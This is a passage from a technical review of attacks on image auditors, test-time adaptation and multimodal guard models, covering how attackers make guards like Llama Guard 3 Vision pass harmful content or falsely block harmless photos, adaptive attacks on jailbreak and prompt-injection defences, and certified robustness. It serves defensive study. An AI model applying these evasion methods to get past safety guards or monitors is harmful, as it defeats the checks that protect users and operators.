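Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, objected that such attacks assumed too much. In the second study, for example, the attacker could see other users' images and the model's current weights. Su and colleagues gave the attacker access only to the original weights and his own inputs. Simple methods were still vulnerable, but some advanced ones were barely affected. On degraded CIFAR-10 images, the strongest attack on a basic method called TENT raised the error rate for other users from 19.7% to 73.9%. The same attack on CoTTA, a more cautious method, raised it only from 16.5% to 17.5%.

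They also tested a filter, similar to PRISM's test, that let the model learn only from images on which it was confident. Against poisoned images that made the model uncertain, the filter reduced the error rate from 73.9% to 35.9%. Against images that made it confidently wrong, the rate fell only from 54.1% to 46.2%, which was worse than not adapting (43.8%). This suggests that PRISM's test could work well against ordinary triggers but fail against images designed to pass it. Requiring the model to give consistent answers to altered copies of each image reduced the error rate to 24.0% for the images that made it confidently wrong.

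An attack can also target only some inputs. In *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) made clean models behave as if they had a backdoor. The attacker's images were processed in the same batch as other users' images and changed the model so that it gave the target class to about 90% of images with a trigger. Its other predictions looked almost normal, so the operator would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

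This attack relies on inputs in a batch affecting one another inside the model. PRISM's frozen CLIP gives an image the same embedding whatever else is in the batch. A generative auditor is more exposed because PRISM rescales the auditor's text scores within each batch. One image with an extreme score would push the other images' text scores closer together and could change PRISM's verdicts on them. Xu and colleagues report no test of this.

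### Making the records harder to move

A defender could use one threshold for accepting an answer and a stricter one for learning from it. Images that barely pass would then receive their label without affecting the records. But PRISM would update its prototypes only from easy images, and the average accepted margin would rise, so PRISM would probably reject more unusual but correct images.

Another option is to watch how the records change. Lovisotto and colleagues found that poisoned updates tend to push the stored record in a consistent direction, and a detector based on this caught over 99% of attacks after two attempts. Legitimate changes, such as growing a beard, can also push the record in a consistent direction. With such changes included, and the detector set so that its false-alarm and miss rates were equal, those rates were between 7% and 14%. A similar detector for a road camera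 might flag the arrival of winter as an attack.

*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes an existing method that replaces averages with medians, so that a few extreme inputs have little effect. PRISM would need to store past embeddings to do this, which it currently avoids. A median would also help less against images that sit just inside the accepted range. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that current benchmarks mainly test natural changes in the data, so it is still unclear which defences would work against deliberate attacks.

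The simplest protection may be to start with better records. Xu and colleagues suggest adapting the auditor with a few verified images from the domain. A defender could build each prototype from 20 checked photographs of a sign and give it the weight of 1,000 accepted images. By Kloft and Laskov's formula, an attacker would then need about 1,700 images to move it by one radius, compared with about ten for a prototype built from six images. However, the prototype would also adapt more slowly to a new camera or a change in the weather.

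## Guard models for harmful content and attacks that cause false alarms

An attacker can try to make a guard model pass harmful content or block harmless content. Most security research concerns harmful content that gets through, but a guard that blocks ordinary requests can make a service useless to the people the guard is meant to protect.

### How a guard reaches its verdict

Llama Guard 3 Vision is a typical design. Chi and colleagues built it from a Llama model with 11 billion parameters that accepts images and text. For each check, it receives a numbered list of forbidden categories, the conversation with its image, the required output format, and an instruction to judge either the user's request or the chatbot's reply. It then writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the categories the content violates. The 13 categories include violent crimes, hate, privacy and false information about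 elections. During training, the researchers shuffled the category numbers and left out some categories that an example did not violate, so the model would learn to use the list it was given.

A guard that screens requests runs before the main model, so unlike a consistency auditor, it has no answer to check and can only compare the request with the policy. Its wrong rejections are also harder to recover from. PRISM replaces a wrongly rejected label with the auditor's own, which is often correct, but a user whose request is wrongly rejected by a guard gets no answer.

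Requests are harder to judge than replies. If someone uploads a photo of several objects and asks "how do I buy this", the right verdict depends on which object they mean. In Meta's internal test, the guard caught 62% of unsafe requests and 92% of unsafe replies, and wrongly flagged 5.2% of safe requests and 1.6% of safe replies. But checking replies means running the main model first, even on requests the service will end up refusing.

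### Attacks on Llama Guard 3 Vision

Chi and colleagues also tested how easily an attacker with the guard's weights could make it miss harmful content. They used 100 harmful conversations with images and 100 with text only. One attack made computed changes to the image, and the other added a computed string of characters to the text.

| What the guard judges | What the attacker changes | Missed without attack | Missed under attack |
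|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Image, by up to 8/255 | 21% | 70% |
| Request | Image, without limit | 21% | 82% |
| Reply | Image in the request, by up to 8/255 | 6% | 22% |
| Reply | Image in the request, without limit | 6% | 27% |
| Request | Text of the request | 4% | 72% |
| Reply | Text of the request | 16% | 30% |
| Reply | Text of the reply | 16% | 75% |

The guard resisted attacks much better when it judged replies, because it relied mostly on the reply's own words and the attacker had changed only the request. If the attacker can also change the reply, the guard is no more robust than when it judges requests, as the last row shows. Changing the reply is difficult in practice because the attacker would have to make the main model write the computed string. Chi and colleagues recommend checking both requests and replies.

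They regard these figures as a reasonable upper bound because a real attacker would usually know less. This is doubtful for the image attack, which changed pixel values in steps of 0.1. If the values ran from 0 to 1, a single step was about three times the maximum allowed change of 8/255. A search with smaller steps might have succeeded more often.

Other published attacks have made guard models miss harmful inputs. Chi and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could make the guard flag a safe conversation. They mention in a footnote that this is possible, but write that it "does not seem to be a useful goal".

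### How newer guards compare

Guards have improved considerably since 2024. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeAtlas-VL*, ran ten existing multimodal guards and three of their own on the same tests. They report F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged inputs that really are unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe inputs that the guard flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

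| Guard | Average F1, seven tests with images | Average F1, four text-only tests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 28.7% | 71.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 45.1% | 74.4% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | 69.8% | 79.7% |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 75.6% | 78.8% |
| SafeAtlas Guard-8B | 79.7% | 83.7% |

SafeAtlas Guard is the researchers' own model, and its lead may come partly from how they tested it. It gives a risk score, and they chose a separate cutoff for each test where suitable data existed.

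Llama Guard 3 Vision's average is low partly because it scored zero on two tests that appear to concern the picture alone, which Meta says it was not built to judge. On the other three tests of requests it averaged 42%, still far below the 73% that Meta measured on its internal test. Different policies on what counts as unsafe probably explain some of this gap. When Wang and colleagues had three guards label the same requests and replies, the guards often disagreed, which the researchers attribute to differences in both ability and definitions of unsafe content.

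General-purpose models can also serve as guards without special training. *Omni-UBench* compares 15 models on text, images, audio and video, and MiMo-V2.5, a general-purpose model, did best overall. The benchmark also tests whether verdicts depend on the content at all, by replacing the content of harmful requests with blank placeholders, such as a white image, so that "safe" is always correct. On the image version, the models still answered "unsafe" 26% of the time on average, ranging from 99% for a small Qwen model to zero for MiMo-V2.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The comparison did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

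### Harmless pictures that guards reject

Shi and colleagues studied the attack that Meta's researchers had dismissed. In their scenario, a rival company or a vandal takes ordinary photos, alters them slightly and posts them on social media or image-sharing sites. Other people download the photos and use them in reasonable requests, which the guard then blocks. This is a denial-of-service attack, which keeps legitimate users from using a service. It works through the safety check rather than by overloading the servers, as such attacks usually do. Shi and colleagues also worry that frustrated users will switch the check off.

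The attacker has the guard's weights but doesn't know what people will ask about the photo, so the alteration has to work with almost any text. It must also be hard to see, or people would not share the photo.

The attack makes a harmless photo resemble unsafe pictures in the guard's embedding space, where violent or sexual pictures tend to lie in a different region from everyday scenes. Small pixel changes can move a photo of a van into the unsafe region, although a person still sees a van. When Shi and colleagues plotted the embeddings for Llama Guard 3 Vision, the altered photos lay much closer to real unsafe pictures than the originals did.

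Earlier methods aimed at a single unsafe picture and tended to copy its incidental features, such as colours. Shi and colleagues aimed at what many unsafe pictures have in common. Their success rate was 38% with one reference picture, 82% with 50 and 85% with 100. The accompanying text matters little because guards tend to reject a clearly unsafe picture whatever the user asks about it. Even with no text, Llama Guard 3 Vision rejected 75% of the altered photos from one dataset and 78% from the other.

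The researchers had GPT-4o-mini look at each photo and write ten plausible user requests. For a photo of a small teal van, these included explaining what the raised roof was for, repainting the van red and writing a story about an artist who travels in it. The attacker used none of these requests when altering the photo.

The table shows how often each guard rejected these requests with photos from TextVQA, a standard set of pictures with questions. It uses MLLM-Refusal for comparison because this was the best of the three earlier methods on this dataset at 16/255.

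| Guard | MLLM-Refusal, 16/255 | New attack, 8/255 | New attack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 68.7% | 78.4% | 82.8% |
| LLaVA-Guard v1.2 | 62.3% | 77.5% | 79.2% |
| Qwen-Guard v1.2 | 64.8% | 80.6% | 85.9% |
| ShieldVLM | 62.3% | 70.4% | 75.6% |

Results on a second dataset were similar. Shi and colleagues summarise their success rate as 78% to 84%, although their full results at 16/255 range from 75.6% to 85.9%. The older method did almost as well as the new one when the attacker knew the exact wording (96.5% compared with 98.9% on Llama Guard 3 Vision), but it was weak on requests the attacker had not prepared for.

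Without the alterations, the guards flagged almost none of these requests. This is weak evidence of how often they raise false alarms in ordinary use, because Shi and colleagues had removed photos that Llama Guard 3 Vision flagged and replaced requests that caused an alarm when paired with the original photo. But the selection means that nearly every alarm on the altered photos must come from the alteration. The researchers did not ask people whether they could see the changes. People are more likely to notice them at 16/255 than at 8/255, but using 8/255 lowered the attack's success rate on these photos by only 2 to 5 percentage points.

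An attacker can also choose which type of violation the guard model falsely reports. By using reference pictures from only one category, Shi and colleagues made Llama Guard 3 Vision label harmless photos as violent crime in 80.6% of cases and as sex-related crime in 79.8%. If a service suspends accounts after repeated violations, the victim could lose access to their account as well as having individual requests blocked.

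### How much the attacker needs to know

All four guards have public weights, so an attacker can download them. But the altered photos worked almost only on the guard they were made for. Shi and colleagues measured success rates between 0.7% and 3.7% on the other three. An operator who keeps the choice of guard secret, or has trained a private one, is therefore fairly safe from photos made for a different guard.

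A rival company would welcome this limit, because its own service would keep working. *Refusing Safe Prompts for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced MLLM-Refusal, had already described this motive for attacks on chatbots. In a test with only ten pairs of images and questions, images altered to target three known chatbots at once caused refusals 80% to 90% of the time on those three and never on a fourth. The result suggests that an attacker who is unsure which public guard a service uses could target several with one image.

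Shi and colleagues think the photos fail on other guards because the guards have different image encoders. If so, a private guard that reuses a public guard's encoder could be vulnerable. The results of Shao and colleagues are mildly reassuring, because images made for one of their chatbots had little effect on another with the same type of encoder. However, their attack targeted the chatbot's final words, and one that targets the encoder's output might carry over more easily.

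An attacker who can only send queries may also succeed, at least with text. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, looked for short strings that make a guard reject any request containing them. With the weights of Llama Guard 3, a text-only guard, they found strings of about 30 characters that blocked over 97% of requests. With queries alone, strings in the best position still blocked about 87%, though the search for them drew on words that had often worked in the attack with the weights. Strings made for Llama Guard 3 blocked 65.8% of requests on Llama Guard 2, a close relative, but only 0.7% on GPT-4o.

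The text attack requires a way into the victim's requests, such as malware that edits the templates in an app, while the image attack only requires people to share a picture. But to disrupt a whole service, the altered pictures would have to make up a noticeable share of all uploads. Making specific images unusable would be easier, such as one company's product photos or a news photo that thousands of people want to ask about.

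The threat would remain without the guard, because chatbots can refuse requests on their own. *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (2025) reports that image changes of 4/255 made each of four models refuse at least 88% of harmless requests.

### Possible defences and their costs

Many services compress or resize pictures before checking them, which might destroy a delicate alteration. Such processing helped only a little in Shi and colleagues' tests on Llama Guard 3 Vision, with alterations limited to 8/255. The attack's success rate fell from 78.4% to 71.2% with JPEG compression, 67.0% with blurring and 61.4% with averaging over neighbouring pixels. The attacker had not prepared for any of these steps, and one who expected compression could try to make alterations that survive it.

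Stronger defenses reduce the model's accuracy in normal use. Shao and colleagues found that adding random noise to images weakened their attack on one chatbot but reduced the chatbot's accuracy on ordinary questions from 92% to about 80%. DiffPure, the cleaning method described earlier, reduced it to 78%. Training the chatbot on altered images reduced refusals to around 60% but also reduced accuracy considerably.

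The guard could also ignore the picture and read only the text. Altered photos then couldn't mislead it, but it would miss harmful ones. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, gave two text-only guards 100 harmful requests written out plainly. One guard blocked all 100 as text and the other blocked 81, but neither blocked any when the same words were shown in a picture. A multimodal guard blocked 99 in either format.

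Because attacks transfer poorly between guards, a service might do better to run two guards with different encoders and block a request only if both flag it. A photo altered to trigger one guard would then rarely cause a block. But harmful content would get through whenever either guard missed it, and an attacker who knew both could target both. The service could instead send requests that only one guard flags to a slower, more careful check. The results of Wang and colleagues suggest that this check would be busy, since guards often give different verdicts even without an attack.

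Judging the reply instead of the request might help too. Image changes had much less effect on Llama Guard 3 Vision when it judged replies, although Meta tested only whether it missed harmful content. Shi and colleagues attacked only the screening of requests, so it is unknown whether their photos would cause false alarms about harmless replies.

Operators can at least count a guard's blocks separately from the chatbot's own refusals, because a guard usually returns a fixed message when it blocks a request. Most published results combine the two. In one comparison by Zhang, Guan and colleagues, a system with a multimodal guard refused all 100 harmful requests, and 99 of those refusals came from the guard. A system with a text-only guard refused 91, none of which came from the guard. A sudden rise in the guard's blocks, with no change in the chatbot's refusals, would be a reason to inspect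 the pictures in the blocked requests.

### Strict and lenient thresholds

If a guard gives a risk score, the operator must choose the threshold at which the system blocks a request. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 100, and that a harmless photo scores 10 and a harmful one 80. With a threshold of 50, an attacker has to raise the harmless photo's score by 40 points to get it blocked, or lower the harmful photo's score by 30 to get it through. A stricter threshold of 30 changes these distances to 20 and 50, which makes harmful content harder to get through but false alarms easier to cause. As with PRISM's threshold, no setting protects against both kinds of attack.

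Even without an attacker, a model that catches more harmful content can also raise more false alarms. In Meta's internal test, GPT-4o caught 84% of unsafe requests, compared with 62% for Llama Guard 3 Vision, but it also flagged 48.5% of safe requests, compared with 5.2%. Chi and colleagues counted GPT-4o's refusals to classify as "unsafe" verdicts, which made it look stricter than its actual judgments were.

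Two tests in *Omni-UBench* show how newer models vary. One contains requests in which the picture and text are harmless separately but mean something harmful together. The other pairs harmless pictures with harmless instructions whose wording is common in attacks, such as asking for the steps of an activity shown in the picture.

| Model | Harmful combinations caught | Harmless requests flagged |
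|---|---|---|
| OmniGuard-7B | 8% | 3% |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 12% | 4% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 37% | 25% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, trained as a guard | 49% | 47% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 58% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 37% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 73% | 74% |

MiMo-V2.5 caught many more harmful combinations than the untrained Qwen model, with the same share of false alarms. Training the Qwen model as a guard mostly made it stricter. It caught 12 percentage points more of the harmful combinations but also flagged 22 points more of the harmless requests. These harmless requests are deliberately difficult, and the models flagged far fewer ordinary ones. The trained Qwen model wrongly flagged almost none of the general picture questions.

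A guard's verdict can be almost arbitrary when an item's score is near the threshold. Wang and colleagues asked people which of two items was riskier and compared their answers with SafeAtlas Guard's scores. When the scores were less than 5 points apart, people agreed with the guard's order for 34% of the pairs, chose the opposite order for 28% and called the rest a tie. When the scores were at least 50 points apart, they agreed with the guard for 97% of the pairs. An operator could therefore pass items with low scores, block those with high scores and send the rest to a human reviewer.

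This would help with genuine borderline cases but probably not with Shi and colleagues' photos. Their method keeps pushing the guard towards "unsafe", so an altered photo may score well above the range that gets a review. Users would need a way to appeal even when the guard gives a high score. A reviewer could clear the photo of the van in seconds, but the operator would have to pay for a review each time someone appealed over an altered photo.

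## How the auditor's robustness is measured

PRISM's main results are clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) for the whole system, while tests of guard models usually report how much harmful and harmless content the guard flags. These numbers are useful, but each omits cases that a defender would want to know about.

### What a low attack success rate can hide

A defence can reach a low ASR by ruining the classifier's accuracy on clean images. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 published backdoor defences and reran 15 under common conditions. On CIFAR-100, a defence called AIBD cut the average ASR to 0.1% when the attacker had tampered with 1% of the training data, but the defended classifiers got only 2.9% of clean images right. Fewer than half of the 183 papers reported clean accuracy, which reveals this failure.

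The ASR also counts only predictions of the attacker's chosen class, so if PRISM relabels a triggered stop sign "yield", the attack is scored as a failure. Xu and colleagues don't report how often PRISM's final answer to a triggered image is correct. On CIFAR-10, that accuracy is probably close to CLIP's 87%. On GTSRB, where CLIP alone correctly identifies only a quarter of the signs, it could be much lower.

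The system's attack success rate (ASR) also does not show which model stopped the attack. On GTSRB, the FLIP backdoor fooled the undefended classifier only 38.8% of the time, so most of the attacks that failed against PRISM would have failed without it. The system's ASR can also hide how badly an attack misled the auditor, so the auditor's own ASR is useful too. When the word "Plane" was in the picture, PRISM's ASR was 15.6%, but that of its auditor, CLIP, was 60.1%.

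An attacker who can try again has better odds than the ASR suggests. If each attempt had an independent 15.6% chance, ten attempts would give

1 − (1 − 0.156)¹⁰ ≈ 82%.

Real attempts are not independent, since some images resist every attempt and others fail immediately. But an attacker who can choose the image needs only one that works.

### Which inputs count

PRISM's detection rate is the share of attacked images it rejects among those that fooled the audited model. Suppose 600 of 1,000 attacked images fool the audited model and PRISM rejects 570 of those. The detection rate is 95%, although those 570 rejections are 57% of all attacked images. Xu and colleagues reasonably exclude failed attacks so that they don't inflate the result. They similarly define the false-positive rate as the share of clean images PRISM rejects among those the audited model classified correctly.

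These two choices leave half of the possible cases uncounted.

| Input | Audited model's answer | Where PRISM's metrics count it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked | Target class | Detection rate |
| Attacked | Anything else | Neither rate |
| Clean | Correct | False-positive rate |
| Clean | Wrong | Neither rate |

An attack that fools only the auditor belongs in the second row, so it changes neither rate. The attack success rate (ASR) would count the error only if the final answer was the target class.

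On GTSRB, PRISM detected 100% of the FLIP attacks that had fooled the classifier, yet the system's attack success rate was 4.8%. Under PRISM's rule, this can happen if PRISM rejects the target class and then gets the same class from the auditor, or if it overrules a correct answer and replaces it with the target class.

Some of the published rates are inconsistent. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, the detection rate is 98.9% and the ASR is zero, even though any attack that fools the classifier and isn't rejected counts as a success. The two figures therefore probably come from different images. For one attack on MNIST, the paper reports a detection rate of 10.0% and an ASR of zero. The 10.0% looks like a misprint for 100.0%, but the published MNIST average of 88.7% was calculated using 10.0%. With 100.0%, the average would be 96.9%.

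For a detector that outputs a score, ROC-AUC can also be misleading because it averages over all possible thresholds, including many that no operator would use. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested reduced versions of their detector for perturbed images. The simplest version had a ROC-AUC of 94.7% and the full version 98.7%, but at a false-positive rate of 5%, the simplest version missed 26% of the attacks and the full version 7%.

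### When attacks are rare

Even a very good detection rate can produce mostly false alarms. The share of rejections that are really attacks is

p × D / (p × D + (1 − p) × F),

where p is the share of inputs that are attacks, D the detection rate and F the false-positive rate. PRISM's CIFAR-10 averages are D = 99.5% and F = 5.8%.

Suppose 100 of 100,000 inputs are attacks and all 100 fool the classifier. PRISM catches about 100 of them and also rejects about 5,800 of the 99,900 clean inputs, so fewer than 2% of its rejections are attacks. Attacks would have to make up about 5.5% of all inputs for half of the rejections to be attacks.

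The figure of 5,800 is approximate because PRISM's false-positive rate covers only clean images that the classifier got right. The undefended classifiers got 92.0% of clean images right on average, so PRISM would reject about 5,300 correct answers. It would also reject some of the roughly 8,000 wrong ones. Those rejections are useful, but they lower the share of rejections that are attacks, which is between 0.7% and 1.8% depending on how many wrong answers PRISM rejects.

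The harm from a false rejection depends on what the system does next. PRISM returns the auditor's answer, so a false rejection lowers accuracy only if that answer is wrong. On Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, PRISM rejected 39.3% of the clean images that a GCB-backdoored classifier had labelled correctly, yet clean accuracy rose from 56.9% to 62.4%. For every 1,000 clean images, PRISM rejected about 224 correct answers, but the auditor's replacements were right for about 279 images, including some that the classifier had got wrong.

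A system that sends rejected images to a person lacks this protection. In the example with 100 attacks, someone would have to review about 5,900 images to find them. Guard models have the same problem. At the rates Meta measured for Llama Guard 3 Vision, if one request in 1,000 were unsafe, only about 1.2% of the blocked requests would be unsafe.

### Attackers who know the defence

An attack success rate (ASR) describes only the attacks that the researchers tried. An attacker who can choose any permitted attack will do at least as well as the best one tested, and possibly much better, so a fixed set of attacks gives only a lower bound on how weak the defence is. The test can prove that the defence has a weakness, but a better attack may exist even if every tested one fails.

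Robustness is usually tested with an adaptive attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines this as an attack designed after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of how it works. The only limit on the attacker is the threat model, which states what the attacker is assumed to be able to see and change. If the defender changes the defence, the attacker must be allowed to adapt again.

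The same paper recommends combining attacks image by image, so that an image counts as a success for the attacker if any of the attacks works on it. If three attacks each have an ASR of 10% and never succeed on the same images, an attacker who tries all three succeeds on 30%. Averaging the ASR over attacks also understates the risk, because an attacker can choose the most effective one. PRISM's average ASR on CIFAR-10 is 0.8% across 11 backdoors, but the most effective, GCB, succeeded 4.4% of the time.

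Designers can know about adaptive attacks and still test their defences poorly. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, even though the designers had tried to run adaptive attacks of their own. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" because each defence needs its own attack.

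*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) showed that software can do part of the work of designing attacks for a particular defence. The software searches for a combination of reusable attack components that suits the defence. On 10 of 24 defended models, it found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial images than AutoAttack, the standard testing tool, and on the rest its attacks were similar or stronger. However, the search can only combine components that people have included.

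The same has happened with defences for language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 of them. Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the 12. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), defences that had stopped nearly all fixed attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive ones, although the test cases were chosen because they were vulnerable. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports that about one in three adaptive attempts succeeded against a guard that had almost completely stopped a fixed attack.

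Abad and colleagues found that an adaptive attacker was considered for about 58% of the 183 backdoor defences. The share was 67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences. The newest of the five attacks used most often in the papers dated from 2021.

Xu and colleagues tested PRISM's robustness better than most, but their adaptive tests were mild. They used only ordinary triggers in hostile streams and one fixed word, and did not search for a stronger attack.

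Each change to the auditor needs a new test. For example, one of their proposed repairs is to replace the class names with example images, on the grounds that written words cannot manipulate a visual reference. But the word "Plane" in a picture changes that picture's embedding, whatever the auditor compares it with. The attack could still work if some of the example images contained writing, or if CLIP placed pictures of written words near pictures of the objects they name.

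### An audit that starts from the assumptions

Testing a defence's assumptions directly can explain a failure as well as reveal it. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, did this in August 2026 for defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a language model comply with a harmful request. They followed four steps for each defence:

1. Identify the assumption that the defence depends on.
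2. Ask whether the attack can satisfy that assumption at all.
3. Predict what the results should look like if it doesn't.
4. Run the test and compare the results with the prediction.

They fixed the predictions before looking at the data, which made it harder to invent an explanation afterwards.

The audit covered six defences and six open-weight models, with 13,800 evaluation records. Most of the defences had been designed for attacks that add strange-looking strings of characters to a prompt, but the audit used prompts in fluent, ordinary language. It tested five of the defences against single prompts.

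| Defence | Average ASR | Models with a higher ASR than without a defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | – |
| SmoothLLM, which changes random characters | 15.2% | 2 of 6 |
| Erase-and-Check, which deletes the end and checks the rest | 13.2% | 3 of 6 |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing, which masks and refills words | 10.7% | 1 of 6 |
| Semantic Smoothing, which rewords the prompt | 16.0% | 3 of 6 |
| Perplexity filter, which flags improbable text | 11.5% | 2 of 6 |

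The Erase-and-Check defence is designed for attacks whose harmful part is at the end of the prompt. If the harmful meaning runs through the whole prompt, deleting more text should make no difference. The attack success rate was 13.16% whether the defence deleted up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt, which suggests that this is why it failed. The perplexity filter's main test, which looks for improbable text, flagged none of 3,000 records because the prompts read like normal writing.

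The sixth defence monitored conversations in which the attacker spread a request over four turns. It missed 87.9% of the 2,526 successful attacks and raised an alarm in 15.1% of conversations in which no attack succeeded, so an alarm was slightly less likely during a successful attack than otherwise. The original researchers had reported a success rate of 93% for the monitor on their own benchmark. Their paper did not specify how the monitor should add up its evidence over several turns, so Pratap and colleagues had to supply that rule.

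They conclude that defences can make models less safe. The clearest example is SmoothLLM, which raised one model's attack success rate from 24% to 38%. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they compared 30 pairs of model and defence without adjusting for the number of comparisons, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time in a single comparison.

Some of the other increases are very unlikely to have been caused by the defence. The perplexity filter can only block prompts, so it cannot make a model more willing to comply. Yet one model's ASR rose from zero to 5% with the filter in place. Random variation between runs or a difference in the set-up must explain that rise, and could also explain other small increases. Several runs without any defence would have shown how much the ASR varies by itself.

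The numbers do not apply to image auditors, but much of the method does. PRISM can also do harm, so a test should look for increases in error as well as decreases. Results for one kind of attack are a poor predictor of results for another. One model in the audit refused all single-prompt attacks when it had no defence, but complied with 75.7% of multi-turn attacks. Similarly, PRISM's resistance to eleven backdoors is little evidence that it would resist computed pixel changes.

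Image tests are also easier to score, because checking whether a system called a frog an airplane doesn't require a language model. Pratap and colleagues needed a language model to judge whether each reply was harmful, and people checked only a sample.

Raising the setting ζ makes PRISM's test stricter. Based on PRISM's rule, the ASR should then respond in one of three ways, depending on which model the attack has fooled.

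| Models fooled by the attack | Effect of a stricter test on the ASR |
|---|---|
| Audited model only | Falls or stays at zero |
| Auditor only | Rises |
| Both, towards the same class | Does not change |

Running a new attack at several values of ζ would help show which assumption had failed. Each run should start from the same records, because ζ also affects what PRISM learns. A real attack would mix these cases across images. Xu and colleagues varied ζ for ordinary backdoors but do not report doing so for the typographic attack.

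### What a certificate guarantees

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's answer. The proof puts an upper bound on what an attacker can achieve, which testing against a list of attacks cannot do, and it holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defence.

The best-known method for large networks is randomized smoothing, for which *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved the first tight guarantee. The defender adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and at least a share p of all possible noisy copies would get that answer, no change shorter than

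R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter it. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a bell curve, and p must be above one half. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, which run from 0 to 1 here.

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the certified radius R is 0.32. Moving all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a change of length 1.74, more than five times the radius. Adding a few bright letters gives an even larger change, since changing 20 pixels by half of the range in each colour gives a length of 3.9. The proof would therefore cover neither the usual full-strength perturbation nor a typographic attack.

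The defender can only estimate p from a limited number of noisy copies, and a cautious estimate needs many of them. According to Pratap and colleagues, if all N copies get the same answer, the lower limit on p at the usual 95% level is 0.025 to the power 1/N. Ten copies give a limit of 0.69 and a radius of only 0.125. The auditor has to process about 35 unanimous copies to raise the limit to 0.9.

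CLIP is harder to certify because users can change its list of classes at any time, and each new list creates a new classifier. *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (2023) treats the classifier for a new prompt as a slightly altered version of one that has already been certified, and reuses much of the earlier work instead of starting again. A faster variant assumes that the embeddings of noisy copies of an input follow a bell curve, so its results are reliable only if that assumption holds.

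Certifying CLIP's robustness would not certify PRISM as a whole. The certificate applies to the class that CLIP ranks first, but PRISM accepts or rejects an answer by comparing a margin with a threshold. The prototypes and thresholds also change as new images arrive, so a certificate may stop applying. A proof for the whole system would have to cover the margin, the current prototypes and thresholds, and the audited model's response to the altered image.

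A certificate guarantees that an answer stays the same under small changes to the input, but the answer can still be wrong. A backdoored auditor could give the target class for a triggered image and for every image close to it. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes an attack that makes changes larger than the certified limit but still hard to see, which leads the defence to issue a certificate for a wrong answer.

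### PRISM's tests and the five assumptions

The table compares Xu and colleagues' experiments with the five assumptions behind trusting an auditor. Independence has two rows because the evidence is much better for ordinary triggers than for attacks designed to fool the auditor.

| Assumption | Status | What the experiments covered | What they left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The auditor's weights are clean | Partly tested | Three backdoored versions of CLIP, and one backdoored specialist model for tissue images | Whether the usual version of CLIP has a backdoor |
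| Its errors are independent, for ordinary triggers | Tested | Eleven backdoors, with all eleven run on five datasets | Separate results for pairs of similar classes |
| Its errors are independent, for attacks computed on the auditor | Untested | Nothing | Pixel patterns computed on CLIP, and classifiers trained to respond to them |
| It knows the domain | Tested | 17 datasets, on which CLIP's own accuracy ranged from 13% to 97% | Classes that the auditor regularly confuses |
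| It judges by what the picture shows | Partly tested | One written word, and mixtures of two ordinary classes | Other words, and pictures with the object blurred or removed |
| The attack leaves the true meaning visible | Partly tested | Blends with the target class at five strengths | People's judgments of the blended images |

"Tested" means that the experiments could have exposed a serious failure and did not. It doesn't mean that the assumption is true in general.

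The tests of the auditor's weights are incomplete because they measured how much damage a backdoor in the auditor would do, but not how likely the auditor is to have one.

PRISM also relies on the images it accepts being mostly genuine, because it learns from them. This assumption has been partly tested, but only with hostile streams that contained ordinary triggers.

### What an evaluation should report

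An evaluation needs results for the audited model alone, the auditor alone and the full system, all on the same images, so that readers can see what each model contributes. It should also include a classifier with no backdoor, since that is presumably what most buyers would be protecting. The clean accuracies in PRISM's main tables come from backdoored classifiers. Abad and colleagues found that many defences noticeably reduce accuracy even when there is no attack.

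The evaluation should state the attacker's access separately for each model. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who have the weights, those who see the model's scores and those who see only its final output. For a public auditor such as CLIP, the sensible default is to assume that the attacker has the auditor's weights, even if the classifier is secret.

The attacker's budget also matters, including computing time and the number of queries and images the attacker may try. Nasr and colleagues assume a large budget because they want to know whether a defence works at all. They argue that a defence that can be broken in 24 hours on a cluster of graphics cards isn't secure merely because the attack took so much computation. An operator may still care how many resources an attack needs, so results at several budgets would be more useful than results at one.

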